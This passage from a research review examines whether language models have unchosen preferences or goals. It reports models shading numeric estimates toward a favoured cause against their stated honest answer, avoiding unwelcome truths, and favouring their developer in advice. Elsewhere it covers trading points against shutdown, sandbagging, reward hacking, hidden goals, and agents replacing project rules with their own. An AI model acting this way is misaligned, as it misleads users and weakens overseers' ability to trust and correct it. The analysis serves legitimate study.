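The preferred outcome gave no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the appeal for effort gave one in 25. Larger differences in utility didn't help, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays. The models had room to improve, since the appeal for effort easily beat a plain prompt, but a preferred outcome didn't improve on that prompt either. The appeal also made the texts longer and their vocabulary rarer, whereas preferred outcomes didn't reliably change length or vocabulary.

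The last row of the table complicates the conclusion that outcomes don't affect effort. The harmful outcomes included funding bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, which any model would presumably rank near the bottom. Even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, the writing was worse than when the prompt mentioned no outcome. The post's one positive result among the largest utility gaps also seemed to come from worse writing for policies that the models ranked low. So a model may do worse work when it strongly disfavours the outcome, even though it doesn't do better work when it favours the outcome. Developers train models not to help with harmful projects, so this isn't evidence of an unchosen objective, but it shows that a described consequence can affect quality.

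Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five models to rate their motivation to do various tasks from 0 to 100, and had another language model grade the results. Reported motivation correlated with performance at 0.33 to 0.41. But these correlations compare different tasks, and the models reported low motivation for repetitive or exhausting ones, such as counting to a billion, which they would also do badly. Their reports might be predictions of their performance, as Ackerman suggests in a reply to a reader of his post.

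Nahum and colleagues kept the task the same and varied the prompt. Promising a $1,000 reward raised the motivation that models reported, but prompts meant to motivate them didn't consistently improve their work. Calling the task meaningless did make the work worse, but this doesn't show a motive either, because a model can follow a hint that effort is pointless without wanting anything.

### Giving up points

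A model that has a preference should also be willing to give something up for it. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this with a game in which taking the most points could bring a penalty such as shutdown, human oversight or reduced computing power. Each model answered 50 times at each of 11 levels of severity, or 550 times for each kind of penalty.

Severity and choice were significantly related in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and stake. Chance alone would produce two or three such results, so the stakes described in the prompt clearly influenced the answers. But with 550 answers, even a modest shift can be significant. The fitted curve reached the point where the model was equally likely to take or forgo the maximum points in only 15 combinations, counting crossings between the lowest and highest levels of severity.

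The points were worth nothing, and no model faced deletion for printing "3", so the game tests only whether a model says it would give something up. In that respect, it resembles the question about the paintings more than the writing contest.

### Stated costs and actual decisions

Questionnaires may also predict behaviour poorly because models describe their own priorities inaccurately. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the values that models say they place on the possible outcomes of medical decisions with the values that best explain their decisions. In each case, the model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. It also estimated the probability that the patient had the illness in a separate prompt, so the researchers could separate its beliefs from its values.

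Suppose that a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5. If the probability of illness is 10 percent, the expected costs are

diagnose illness: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9,
rule it out: 0.1 × 4 = 0.4,
defer: 0.5,

so ruling it out is best. If a missed illness cost 20, ruling it out would have an expected cost of 2, and deferring would be best. A model that gives a missed illness a cost of 20 but keeps ruling illness out in such cases isn't acting on its stated costs.

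The researchers found many mismatches of this kind. The weights that the models said they gave to missed illnesses and false alarms predicted 24 to 60 percent of their decisions, depending on the model and on whether it stated the weights for the task in general or for a specific patient. Weights fitted to the decisions matched 61 to 82 percent of them. Every model said that a missed illness was worse, relative to a false alarm, than its decisions implied.

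The fitted costs have an advantage here because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time, which is easy to match. The fitted costs changed substantially when the researchers put a probability of illness in the prompt, even when it was the model's own estimate. The models then deferred less, and their decisions matched the new fitted costs at least 85 percent of the time. The costs inferred from a model's decisions therefore depend on the prompt.

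Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested their fits on new choices, which removes the first advantage. The models chose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The choices were systematic, and a formula fitted to earlier ones predicted 80.4 percent of new ones. But the models' explanations were only partly reliable, because the attribute a model named as most important was the one with the most weight in the formula only 61 percent of the time.

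This limits what anyone can infer from a questionnaire that fails to predict behaviour. The failure counts against the particular preferences the questionnaire measured, but a model might still have systematic priorities that affect its decisions and that it doesn't report accurately.

### What could a null result mean?

The simplest explanation of the contest results is that the models had no motive to bring about the outcomes they preferred. Ackerman thinks people should assume these models lack desires unless there is evidence otherwise. He also concludes that seemingly misaligned preferences found through paired choices are "likely not a safety concern". The evidence supports his claim about desires better than his claim about safety, because a preference can distort a model's advice without giving it a motive.

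A motive may also exist but be too weak to detect. The interval for the preferred outcomes extends to 53.6 percent, so a small effect is possible, and the BoolQ differences were under one percentage point. Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may overwhelm a model's preferences when the task is to help a user. If so, the preferences could have more effect in ambiguous situations or in models with weaker helpfulness training. They propose varying that training to find out. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so their tests might have missed a model that needed to reason before acting on a preference. They state in the published abstract that they didn't directly measure sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance.

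A third explanation is that the models didn't believe the incentive was real. A reader of Ackerman's post objected that a model can probably tell that the contest is fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did affect the writing. Ackerman added that when the models reasoned before answering, they seldom expressed suspicion and much more often seemed to accept the story.

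The first reply is weaker than it looks, because a mention of ethnic bioweapons could trigger trained caution whether or not the model believed that anyone would build them. Saving pandas has no comparable trained response, so it may work as an incentive only if the model believes the pandas would be saved. The second reply is better evidence, though models don't always write down what influences them. Experimenters could test belief directly with the method that Højmark and colleagues used on graders. They could train one copy of a model on documents describing a sponsor that always keeps its promises, and another on documents describing a sponsor that never does. If preferred outcomes had no effect on either copy, disbelief would be a poor explanation.

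It would also help to compare models with people in the same contest. Someone who cares more about pandas than cockroaches might still write equally good essays for both, out of professional habit or because one essay seems unlikely to matter. Zhou and Ackerman didn't have the budget for a human comparison, so it is hard to say how much a real preference should affect a writer's essays.

### Colouring an answer and driving effort

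Preferences can influence an answer without making a model try harder. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) measured how much various models liked 100 leisure activities. In separate conversations, they asked each model to settle a disagreement among friends by picking one of two activities at random. GPT-5.5 tended to pick the activities it liked, with a correlation of 0.82 between its ratings and how often it picked each activity. Giving it a precise clock, which it could have used as a source of random numbers, reduced the correlation only to 0.53, because it often decided how the digits would determine its pick after seeing them. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation was 0.14.

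In other tests, Betley and colleagues found bias in information that users might rely on. In one, a user asked for research relevant to leaving an interesting job for a better-paid one. When the offer came from Anthropic, the model's developer, 50 percent of Claude Fable 5's responses cited a paper arguing that employees can reshape dull jobs, compared with 15 percent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. This difference can't be detected from a single response.

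The most direct challenge to Zhou and Ackerman's result is a test in which the preferred outcome depended on the model's answer. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimates would fall on each side about half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the good cause's side about 90 percent of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58 percent.

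In one example, the good cause won if the estimate was below 40 million. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows estimates of 54 million, 52.6 million, 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million. The model described 48 million as its honest answer, then lowered the estimate twice more.

Here a consequence did change a model's output, but the model only had to report a different number, which is much easier than writing a better essay, and the prompt said which cause was good. The bias was about as strong when the only stake was whether the user and a friend had to run 200 metres naked, so the models may steer towards whichever result the prompt makes look better. In this test, Betley and colleagues inferred the models' values from the bias and didn't measure them beforehand. They don't claim that the models pursue those values elsewhere.

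An exploratory experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring effort. Models were told to send a small sum in bitcoin to a named recipient with a tool that always returned an error, and the researchers counted how many times they tried. The number of attempts correlated with how much the model said it liked a donation to that recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients, the lowest correlation could well be due to chance. Claude and Gemini tried more often when the user let them choose the recipient than when they were assigned one, even if it was one they had chosen in other trials.

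Persistence of this kind might reflect a preference for certain recipients to have the money. It might also be a milder form of the refusals that Slama and colleagues saw, in which a model gives up sooner on payments it classifies as questionable. An experimenter could test this by adding a neutral recipient and checking whether models try harder for preferred recipients than for the neutral one, or only less hard for disfavored ones. Another test could make a second payment method available without the user mentioning it, and measure whether models look for it more often when the recipient is a preferred one.

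Whether a preference only biases a model's advice or also drives its effort matters for oversight. A developer can detect biased advice by swapping the names in a prompt and comparing many answers. This bias can do considerable harm across millions of users even if no model is trying to achieve anything. A preference that drives effort could lead a model to create opportunities to act on it, which a comparison of answers to fixed questions would miss.

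## Do different models share preferences that nobody chose?

A user who suspects that one model's advice is biased can ask a model from another company, but this helps only if the second model doesn't have the same bias. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more alike as the models become more capable. They compared the utilities of 21 models, two at a time, using *cosine similarity*:

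cos(*u*, *v*) = Σ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / √(Σ *u*ᵢ² × Σ *v*ᵢ²),

where *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the two models' utilities for outcome *i*. The result is 1 if one set of utilities is a scaled copy of the other, near 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are exact opposites. It rose substantially with MMLU score, across model families. Most models' utilities for 150 American policy proposals also clustered tightly together, which fits earlier reports that models lean left. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models converge because their pretraining data overlaps, but they offer this only as a hypothesis.

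As with the corrigibility scores, some of this trend would appear even if every model had the same preferences all along, because weaker models' answers are noisier and noise in two sets of utilities lowers the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*₁*r*₂),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the shares of each set's variation that would reappear if the researchers measured it again. Two models with identical preferences would correlate at only 0.3 if both shares were 30 percent, and at 0.9 if both were 90 percent. Measuring each model's utilities twice would show how much of the convergence is just falling noise.

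Strong models might also agree because many of the questions are easy. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, in which Zhou and Ackerman repeated the exercise on newer models, reports that the preferences were "generally pretty similar across models" and sensible, such as wanting more lives saved rather than fewer. Most people would agree about those too, so it would be more informative to know whether two models agree more than two people do.

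The preferences that models share also depend on the format of the question. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* asked several models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI, such as shutdown, in five formats. Among the five models with complete data, a ranking common to all models and formats explained 18 percent of the variation in scores. Rankings that the models shared only within a particular format explained 30 percent, and rankings distinctive to one model but stable across formats explained 3 percent. Much of the agreement among these models therefore came from responding similarly to a type of question.

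### Letting models pick their own work

Wang and colleagues had 20 models from ten providers start on whichever task they chose, so the choices weren't hypothetical. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). For the same amount of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. This gap tended to be wider in more capable models. Its correlation with a capability index was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that don't, though the weaker correlation could be due to chance.

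In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most questions came from the website Quora, but Wang and colleagues added a category they call "leisure". They had asked each model to write 20 essays about anything it liked, and 84 percent of the essays were contemplative, often about memory or attention. Another model then wrote questions that might have prompted such essays. Nearly every model preferred these questions to all nine categories of Quora questions, and requests for product recommendations and ethical judgments were unpopular with all 20 models.

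The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The effect was equivalent to 310 Elo points, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy" because the model avoids having to disappoint people rather than flattering them.

The third experiment used tasks from real occupations. Scientific and technical work was popular, and real estate, retail and finance were unpopular. The models agreed less about these tasks than about questions.

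| What the models ranked | Median rank correlation between two models |
|---|---|
| Ten types of question | 0.79 |
| Single questions | 0.63 |
| Nine sectors of work | 0.53 |
| Single work tasks | 0.46 |

The leisure category accounts for some of the agreement in the first row. If two models both rank it first and their rankings correlate at 0.79, removing it lowers the correlation to about 0.71. The lower figures for work tasks may partly reflect noise, because several models had much larger position biases on those tasks. But some pairs of models did not agree about sectors at all, and models tended to agree with others of similar strength.

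When the models had free time and tools, their choices differed more than their essays had. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly drew mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

### Does training fail to explain these preferences?

Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences "emergent", meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. They point out that AI companies want models that do tedious work and have no obvious reason to train an aversion to real estate. However, each preference has at least one explanation that is more ordinary.

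Unlike the creative tasks, the tedious ones all have right and wrong answers. A model that gets each temperature right 99 percent of the time has a 45 percent chance of a perfect list of 80, but only a 20 percent chance of a perfect list of 160. The prompt also told models not to show any working. Reinforcement learning with automatic graders penalises mistakes, so it could teach a model to choose the list it is more likely to get right. This doesn't easily explain why more capable models, which make fewer mistakes, avoided the longer lists more, though they might be better at anticipating mistakes. Researchers could test the explanation with boring tasks that are almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out a word, and creative tasks with strict rules, such as writing sentences of exactly nine words.

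The leisure questions differ from the others in more than their subject. A model wrote them, while people wrote the rest, and models often favour model-written text. The leisure questions are also safe and easy to answer. Wang and colleagues' example, a question about what makes fungi so special, could just as well belong to "concept explanation", the next most popular category. Having a model rewrite the human-written questions in the same style would remove the difference in authorship.

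Developers' methods could easily produce the aversion to unwelcome truths. People tend to give low ratings to answers they don't want to hear, so a model trained on ratings might learn to treat questions with such answers as risky. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback is responsible. Their main analysis also relied on each model's own judgement of which questions had unwelcome answers, although labels pooled from all 20 models gave a similar pattern.

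Heavy training on code could explain why the models preferred technical occupations. Their avoidance of real estate tasks is harder to explain, but the models read in the prompt that they would receive the files for some tasks only later. If real estate tasks depend more on such files, the models may have avoided them because they couldn't start yet. Comparing only tasks without files would test this.

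But by-products of training also count as unchosen, and probably no developer wanted a model that avoids unwelcome truths. Wang and colleagues' test for an emergent preference would therefore miss some of the most plausible unchosen preferences.

### Where models disagree

Some preferences point the same way in every model but vary greatly in strength. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investments and fitted the formula

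*V* = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is its standard deviation (a measure of risk) and β is the model's aversion to risk. All 12 were risk averse, but β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B.

The fitted values imply that, about 83 percent of the time, Qwen would choose an investment with an expected return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 30 over a safer one with an expected return of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 10. Ministral would do so about 45 percent of the time. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned a Llama model to two target levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched those levels, so a developer who cared about this preference could set it.

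Other comparisons show a similar mix of agreement and difference. In *do llms have stable preferences*, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 liked and disliked the same tasks, though sometimes to very different degrees. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper on games in which a player divides money, most models favoured equal splits more than people typically do. But changing the prompt, for example to hide the social context, made them keep more for themselves.

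Models disagree most when two values conflict. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models from four developers answered the requests, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value.

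More than 220,000 of about 300,000 requests produced a significant disagreement between at least two of the 12 models. The models form 66 pairs, so each request had many chances to produce one. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. The models tended to prioritise different values: ethical responsibility for Claude models, emotional depth for Gemini, and efficiency for OpenAI's models and Grok.

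These results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. Models can agree that curing a disease is better than receiving a kayak and still disagree about whether to give a hurried manager the paragraph. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so the figures don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use. But an agent's hardest decisions will often involve this kind of conflict, and in those cases the models differ much more than you would expect from their utilities.

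### Pretraining, post-training or each other?

Base models already produce similar text. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), they drew most of their metaphors from a small set of images, much as instruction-tuned models did. Their opinions are more varied. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compared Qwen3 base models with their post-trained versions at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the base models came closer to the distribution of human answers at every size. This fits the idea that a base model can write as many characters and that post-training selects one.

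*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that pretraining can also leave models with different values. A *reward model* scores another model's answers during post-training, and developers usually build it from an existing language model. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same human preferences, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to "Freedom".

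Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pretrained Gemma and Llama models. When they trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference shrank, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A large difference remained in another pair trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, though that pair's training method may have helped preserve it.

Probably nobody at Google or Meta chose this difference, so it is good evidence that pretraining can create an unchosen leaning that survives later training. But it also counts against the idea that overlapping pretraining data makes all models' values alike. The gap between "Love" and "Freedom" widened in larger models, possibly because they put more of their probability on a single answer.

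The next stage is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that this stage largely sets a model's stances on value questions. Preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, changed those stances very little with the usual datasets. Yet *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which compared successive versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, found that the two models' answers kept growing more similar in meaning during preference optimization. These findings are compatible because models can come to cover the same points without changing their stances on disputed questions.

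Pretraining and post-training may also work together. *The One-Word Census* (2026) cites research on random-generation tasks in which supervised fine-tuning concentrated responses on answers that were already likely under the base model, and preference training then operated within that range.

Post-training can also magnify a slight imbalance in its data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on survey answers from pairs of groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in varying proportions. On the questions covered in training, the models sided with the larger group more often than its share of the examples. If 70 percent of the examples gave the Democratic answer, for instance, a model would give that answer more than 70 percent of the time. This happened with all five sequences of training methods, though much less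 when the models reasoned before answering. If several companies hire raters whose opinions lean slightly in the same direction, their models could all lean further that way.

Models can also pick up preferences from each other. Liu and colleagues took teacher models with opposing leanings, had each answer 5,000 ordinary questions, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models' preferences shifted towards their teacher's in every combination tested, even when the questions were school mathematics problems and the smaller model came from a different family. The researchers had given the teachers strong leanings on purpose, so an ordinary teacher may have a weaker effect. Still, a developer who trains a model on answers from another company's model could give it preferences that neither company chose, without seeing anything suspicious in the data.

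None of this shows where the preferences that Wang and colleagues found came from, and they acknowledge that they had no base models to compare. Repeating their experiments on each public version of a model such as OLMo 3 would help, though base models are hard to question. Liu and colleagues didn't score theirs until fine-tuning had taught them to answer with an option number. Another approach is to compare two post-trained versions of one base model, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3.1. Their near-zero correlation is weak evidence that post-training sets preferences, because Hermes gave usable answers to only 37 percent of the prompts and didn't correlate above 0.26 with any model.

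Experiments that change the training text would be more convincing. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) describes an approximation called *grafting* that takes less compute. Researchers train a base model on invented documents, record how its parameters change, and add the same changes to the post-trained version. A researcher could use documents in which AI systems enjoy repetitive work, then see whether the assistant still avoids long lists. If the aversion disappeared, that would show that such text can affect it, though something else might have caused it originally. Grafting also weakens preferences in general, though less than training the assistant directly on the documents, so the researcher would need a control with unrelated documents.

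### What would show that nobody chose a preference?

Different companies' models can share a preference that people chose. For example, every major developer trains its models to avoid helping with weapons, so many people chose the models' shared aversion to weapons. Tracing a preference to pretraining doesn't show that nobody chose it either, because developers can knowingly keep what they find in a base model.

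A convincing case that nobody chose a preference needs evidence of what the developer wanted. Published rules provide some, since a stable preference that contradicts them is probably unintended. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against the company's published specification. All five broke it in 9.7 percent of the requests on which they disagreed most, compared with 0.7 percent of those on which they disagreed least. But many of these violations came from conflicting principles in the specification, and such violations don't reveal what OpenAI wanted. The three models that judged compliance also agreed with each other only about 70 percent of the time.

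The preference also has to be real, so it should appear in several question formats and in choices the model carries out. Its cause has to be identifiable too. Changing the suspected cause, such as the mix of raters, should weaken the preference without affecting the behaviour the developer wanted.

Avoiding unwelcome truths comes closest to meeting these conditions. All 20 models showed it in choices they acted on, developers say they want honest assistants, and human ratings are a plausible cause. No one has tested whether it appears in other formats or whether changing the ratings makes it go away. Risk aversion is a weaker candidate, because a company might well want its model to be cautious with money.

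Before training, developers could list the preferences they are aiming for and give the list to an outside tester, which would make such cases much easier to judge. If the model had a strong preference that wasn't on the list, the developers might just have forgotten to include it, but a preference that contradicted the list would clearly be one they didn't choose.

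## When models fail, do they fail in pursuit of a stable goal?

If a model has a goal its designers did not choose, its mistakes should show a consistent pattern. A model that wanted its users to buy one brand of car would favour that brand whenever it gave bad advice, while a model that had lost track of the conversation might recommend a different unsuitable car each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this consistency by giving models the same tasks many times and checking whether they went wrong in the same way. They concluded that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics accept some of the measurements but doubt that they reveal much about goals.

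### Consistent and inconsistent error

Suppose a model answers one question many times, scoring 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else, and gets it right 40 percent of the time. Its *error* is the average squared distance from a perfect score:

0.6 × (1 − 0)² + 0.4 × (1 − 1)² = 0.60.

This error has two parts. *Bias* is the distance between the model's average score and the target, and *variance* is the average squared distance between single attempts and that average:

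squared bias = (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36,
variance = 0.4 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.4)² = 0.24.

*Error-incoherence* is the fraction of the error that comes from variance, here 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40. A value of 0 means the model errs in the same way every time, and a value near 1 means its errors are almost entirely inconsistent.

With this scoring, error-incoherence on a single question always equals the success rate. Over a set of questions, it is the chance that a model would succeed if it retried a question it had just failed. If a model's success rate on a question rises from 40 to 70 percent, its error halves from 0.60 to 0.30, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.40 to 0.70.

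In a multiple-choice test, the measure also depends on which wrong answers the model gives. Using squared error across the four options, the error-incoherence of the model in the example is still 0.40 if it always picks B when it is wrong, but 0.60 if it spreads its wrong answers evenly over B, C and D. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic score for these tests, but found the same patterns with squared error.

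### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The tasks included MMLU, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), real software bugs (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives. The models attempted each task at least 30 times.

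On all of these tasks, error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues picked this example because it was among the most variable, but it shows how misleading a single answer about self-preservation can be.

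Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. To control for this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, though they were about as accurate. Difficulty therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the extra reasoning may not cause the incoherence. If a model is almost evenly split between two answers, it may reason for longer and also give different answers on different attempts. Consistent with this, raising the reasoning budget through the developers' own settings slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

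A task can be so hard that a model fails it in the same way every time. This weakens one commenter's objection that the trend in the paper is trivial because everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) describes many consistent failures among four models' repeated attempts at 36 hard tasks. The model behaved consistently in 61 combinations of model and task, and in 52 of those its answer was scored as wrong, although about 30 percent of the 52 were correct answers in different words. The researchers defined hard tasks as those that models mostly got wrong, so the high share of consistent failures isn't surprising, but these cases still show that difficulty doesn't always make errors inconsistent.

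*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) helps reconcile the two findings. On tasks agents always failed, they consistently took a wrong path. On tasks they sometimes completed, they failed by gradually drifting, at random, from the approach that worked. This happened in all 11 model families studied. Inconsistent failure is therefore typical of tasks a model can do, but not reliably.

### Larger models, toy optimisers and a survey

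Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU. Larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar split, while Llama 3 models showed no rise on hard questions.

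The arithmetic above suggests that error-incoherence may rise because a larger model sometimes correctly answers questions that a smaller model always gets wrong. On easy questions, the larger model makes few errors and may repeat most of them every time. These would include errors on any questions with a wrong answer key, though Hägele and colleagues assume there are no such questions.

Other evidence about size comes from a survey by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later co-wrote the paper. He proposed a "hot mess theory" that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. Five people ranked 60 animals, well-known humans, organisations and machine learning models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, roughly how well a single fixed goal explains their behaviour. Within each category, the entities that seemed smarter also seemed less coherent. But the raters often disagreed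 about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein warned that people may simply find the aims of intelligent creatures harder to understand.

The researchers also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

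Unlike in the other experiments, the networks here always chose the most probable next token, so a second run from the same starting point would have followed the same path. The variance came from using 4,096 different starting points. The training data also demonstrated only one goal, whereas the worry about unchosen objectives is that several goals may fit the training data equally well, as with the red doors in the maze.

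In the 2026 post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argued that in most of the experiments on model size, coherence improved or stayed the same as models grew. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three kinds of evidence, the survey and the toy networks, show a clear rise in incoherence with intelligence. However, the results for real language models are mixed. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship "inconsistent" and name the effect of longer tasks as their most robust finding.

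### Averaging leaves the consistent part

Combining several attempts reduces variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and bias didn't change. In the example with a 40 percent success rate, averaging eight attempts would cut the variance from 0.24 to 0.03 and leave the squared bias at 0.36, so error-incoherence would be about 8 percent. An agent acting in the world can seldom average its attempts, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

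Averaging also doesn't reduce errors that come from a wrong goal, and training a model to be consistent can make them worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested seven consistency training methods on models with known flaws. The training reduced reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the scoring, in 63 percent of comparisons. But it reduced sycophancy in only 25 percent, and made models more sycophantic overall.

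### Does inconsistent error rule out a goal?

Consistent error doesn't require a goal. A model that has learned a false date will give it every time, and a network too small to follow the optimiser will keep stopping short. RobertM objected that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a model's propensities. This distinction matters for predicting how larger models will fail, though Sohl-Dickstein did not see what it was meant to be. A larger model usually knows more, so it makes fewer errors from ignorance, but that is no reason to expect fewer errors from an unwanted goal, which it might pursue more effectively.

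Hägele and colleagues partly allow for this. They divide bias into the model's deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what developers intended. They believe the second kind was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate where developers specify objectives poorly, because the other errors shrink as models improve. Reward-seeking of the kind Højmark and colleagues measured could be a source of this second kind of bias.

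Inconsistent errors don't rule out a goal either. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to randomise. A poker player who bluffs unpredictably still wants to win. A model that promotes one brand of car might likewise invent a different false claim for each customer. A researcher would find high variance in the claims but almost none in which car the customers bought. The researcher would already need some idea of the goal to choose the right thing to measure.

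Another commenter, David Johnston, gave the best defence of the inference. He argued that a capable model with a wrong objective would usually know which action best served that objective and would take it every time. If the model drew a new objective at random each time, it would keep undoing its own work. Varied failures are therefore some evidence against a stable wrong goal. That seems right, but Johnston described the paper as "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI.

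The evidence is weakest for a model that hides its goal. RobertM objected that the paper rules out such models by assumption, and Sohl-Dickstein answered that they would show up as bias because they would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That bias would appear only if the tests included situations where the model acts on its hidden goal. A model waiting for a better opportunity would answer science questions as well as it could, so its errors would be ordinary mistakes.

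Error-incoherence is also a share of total error, so it doesn't reflect how much harm each error does. Suppose an agent handles 300 routine payments and gets each one right 90 percent of the time. Its total error is 30 and the variance is 27, so its error-incoherence is 90 percent. Adding one payment that it always sends to the wrong account raises the total error to 31 and leaves the variance at 27, so error-incoherence falls only to 87 percent. If that payment is the largest, that error could cost more than all the others combined.

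RobertM made a similar point with a model whose bias was a thousandth of its variance. Sohl-Dickstein thought this would be a much better position, since any unwanted goal would probably differ between copies of the model and change over time. That is reasonable if the small bias is spread evenly over many tasks, but less reassuring if it is concentrated in a few situations where the model has a lot of power.

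They also disagree about what could settle the matter. Sohl-Dickstein expects measured trends in the two kinds of error, bias and variance, to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do, because trends in training loss have often held from toy systems to capable models. But training directly reduces training loss. Developers, as he notes, work to reduce total error and put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. That division could therefore change whenever training methods do.

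The criticism changed how the researchers present their work. One of them agreed in the comments that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, and suggested calling the measure "cross-sample error-consistency". In the revised paper, the researchers replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" but kept the abstract's prediction that future AIs are "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal".

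### Persistence within one attempt

The same researcher noted that they had not measured whether errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other. An agent could adopt a different wrong aim on each attempt and pursue it throughout. Its error-incoherence would be high, but each attempt could do as much damage as an attempt by an agent with a permanent goal.

Agents sometimes persist in this way. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) includes an audit of 100 failed attempts by twelve models. The audit is more recent than the paper's experiments, which date from summer 2025. In 25 of the attempts, the agent replaced a rule in the project's documents with one of its own and defended it through repeated submissions. In another 21, the agent ran a test that showed the violation but did not fix it in any of its four submissions. Another 24 attempts collapsed, for example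 into a loop of identical actions. Most of the attempts by small open models failed like this, so weak models may look aimless partly because they break down before they can persist in anything.

The audit doesn't establish whether an agent would invent the same rule again on a fresh attempt, so it is evidence that the agent sticks to a rule within a task, not that it has a goal across situations. The agent might also have lost track of the original rule. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a post that proposes tests but reports no results, suggests repeating the relevant information just before the agent decides. If the error disappears, the agent had probably lost track. If the agent keeps its own rule after the reminder and returns to it in new tasks, confusion is a much less likely explanation.

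## Can an objective be found inside the network?

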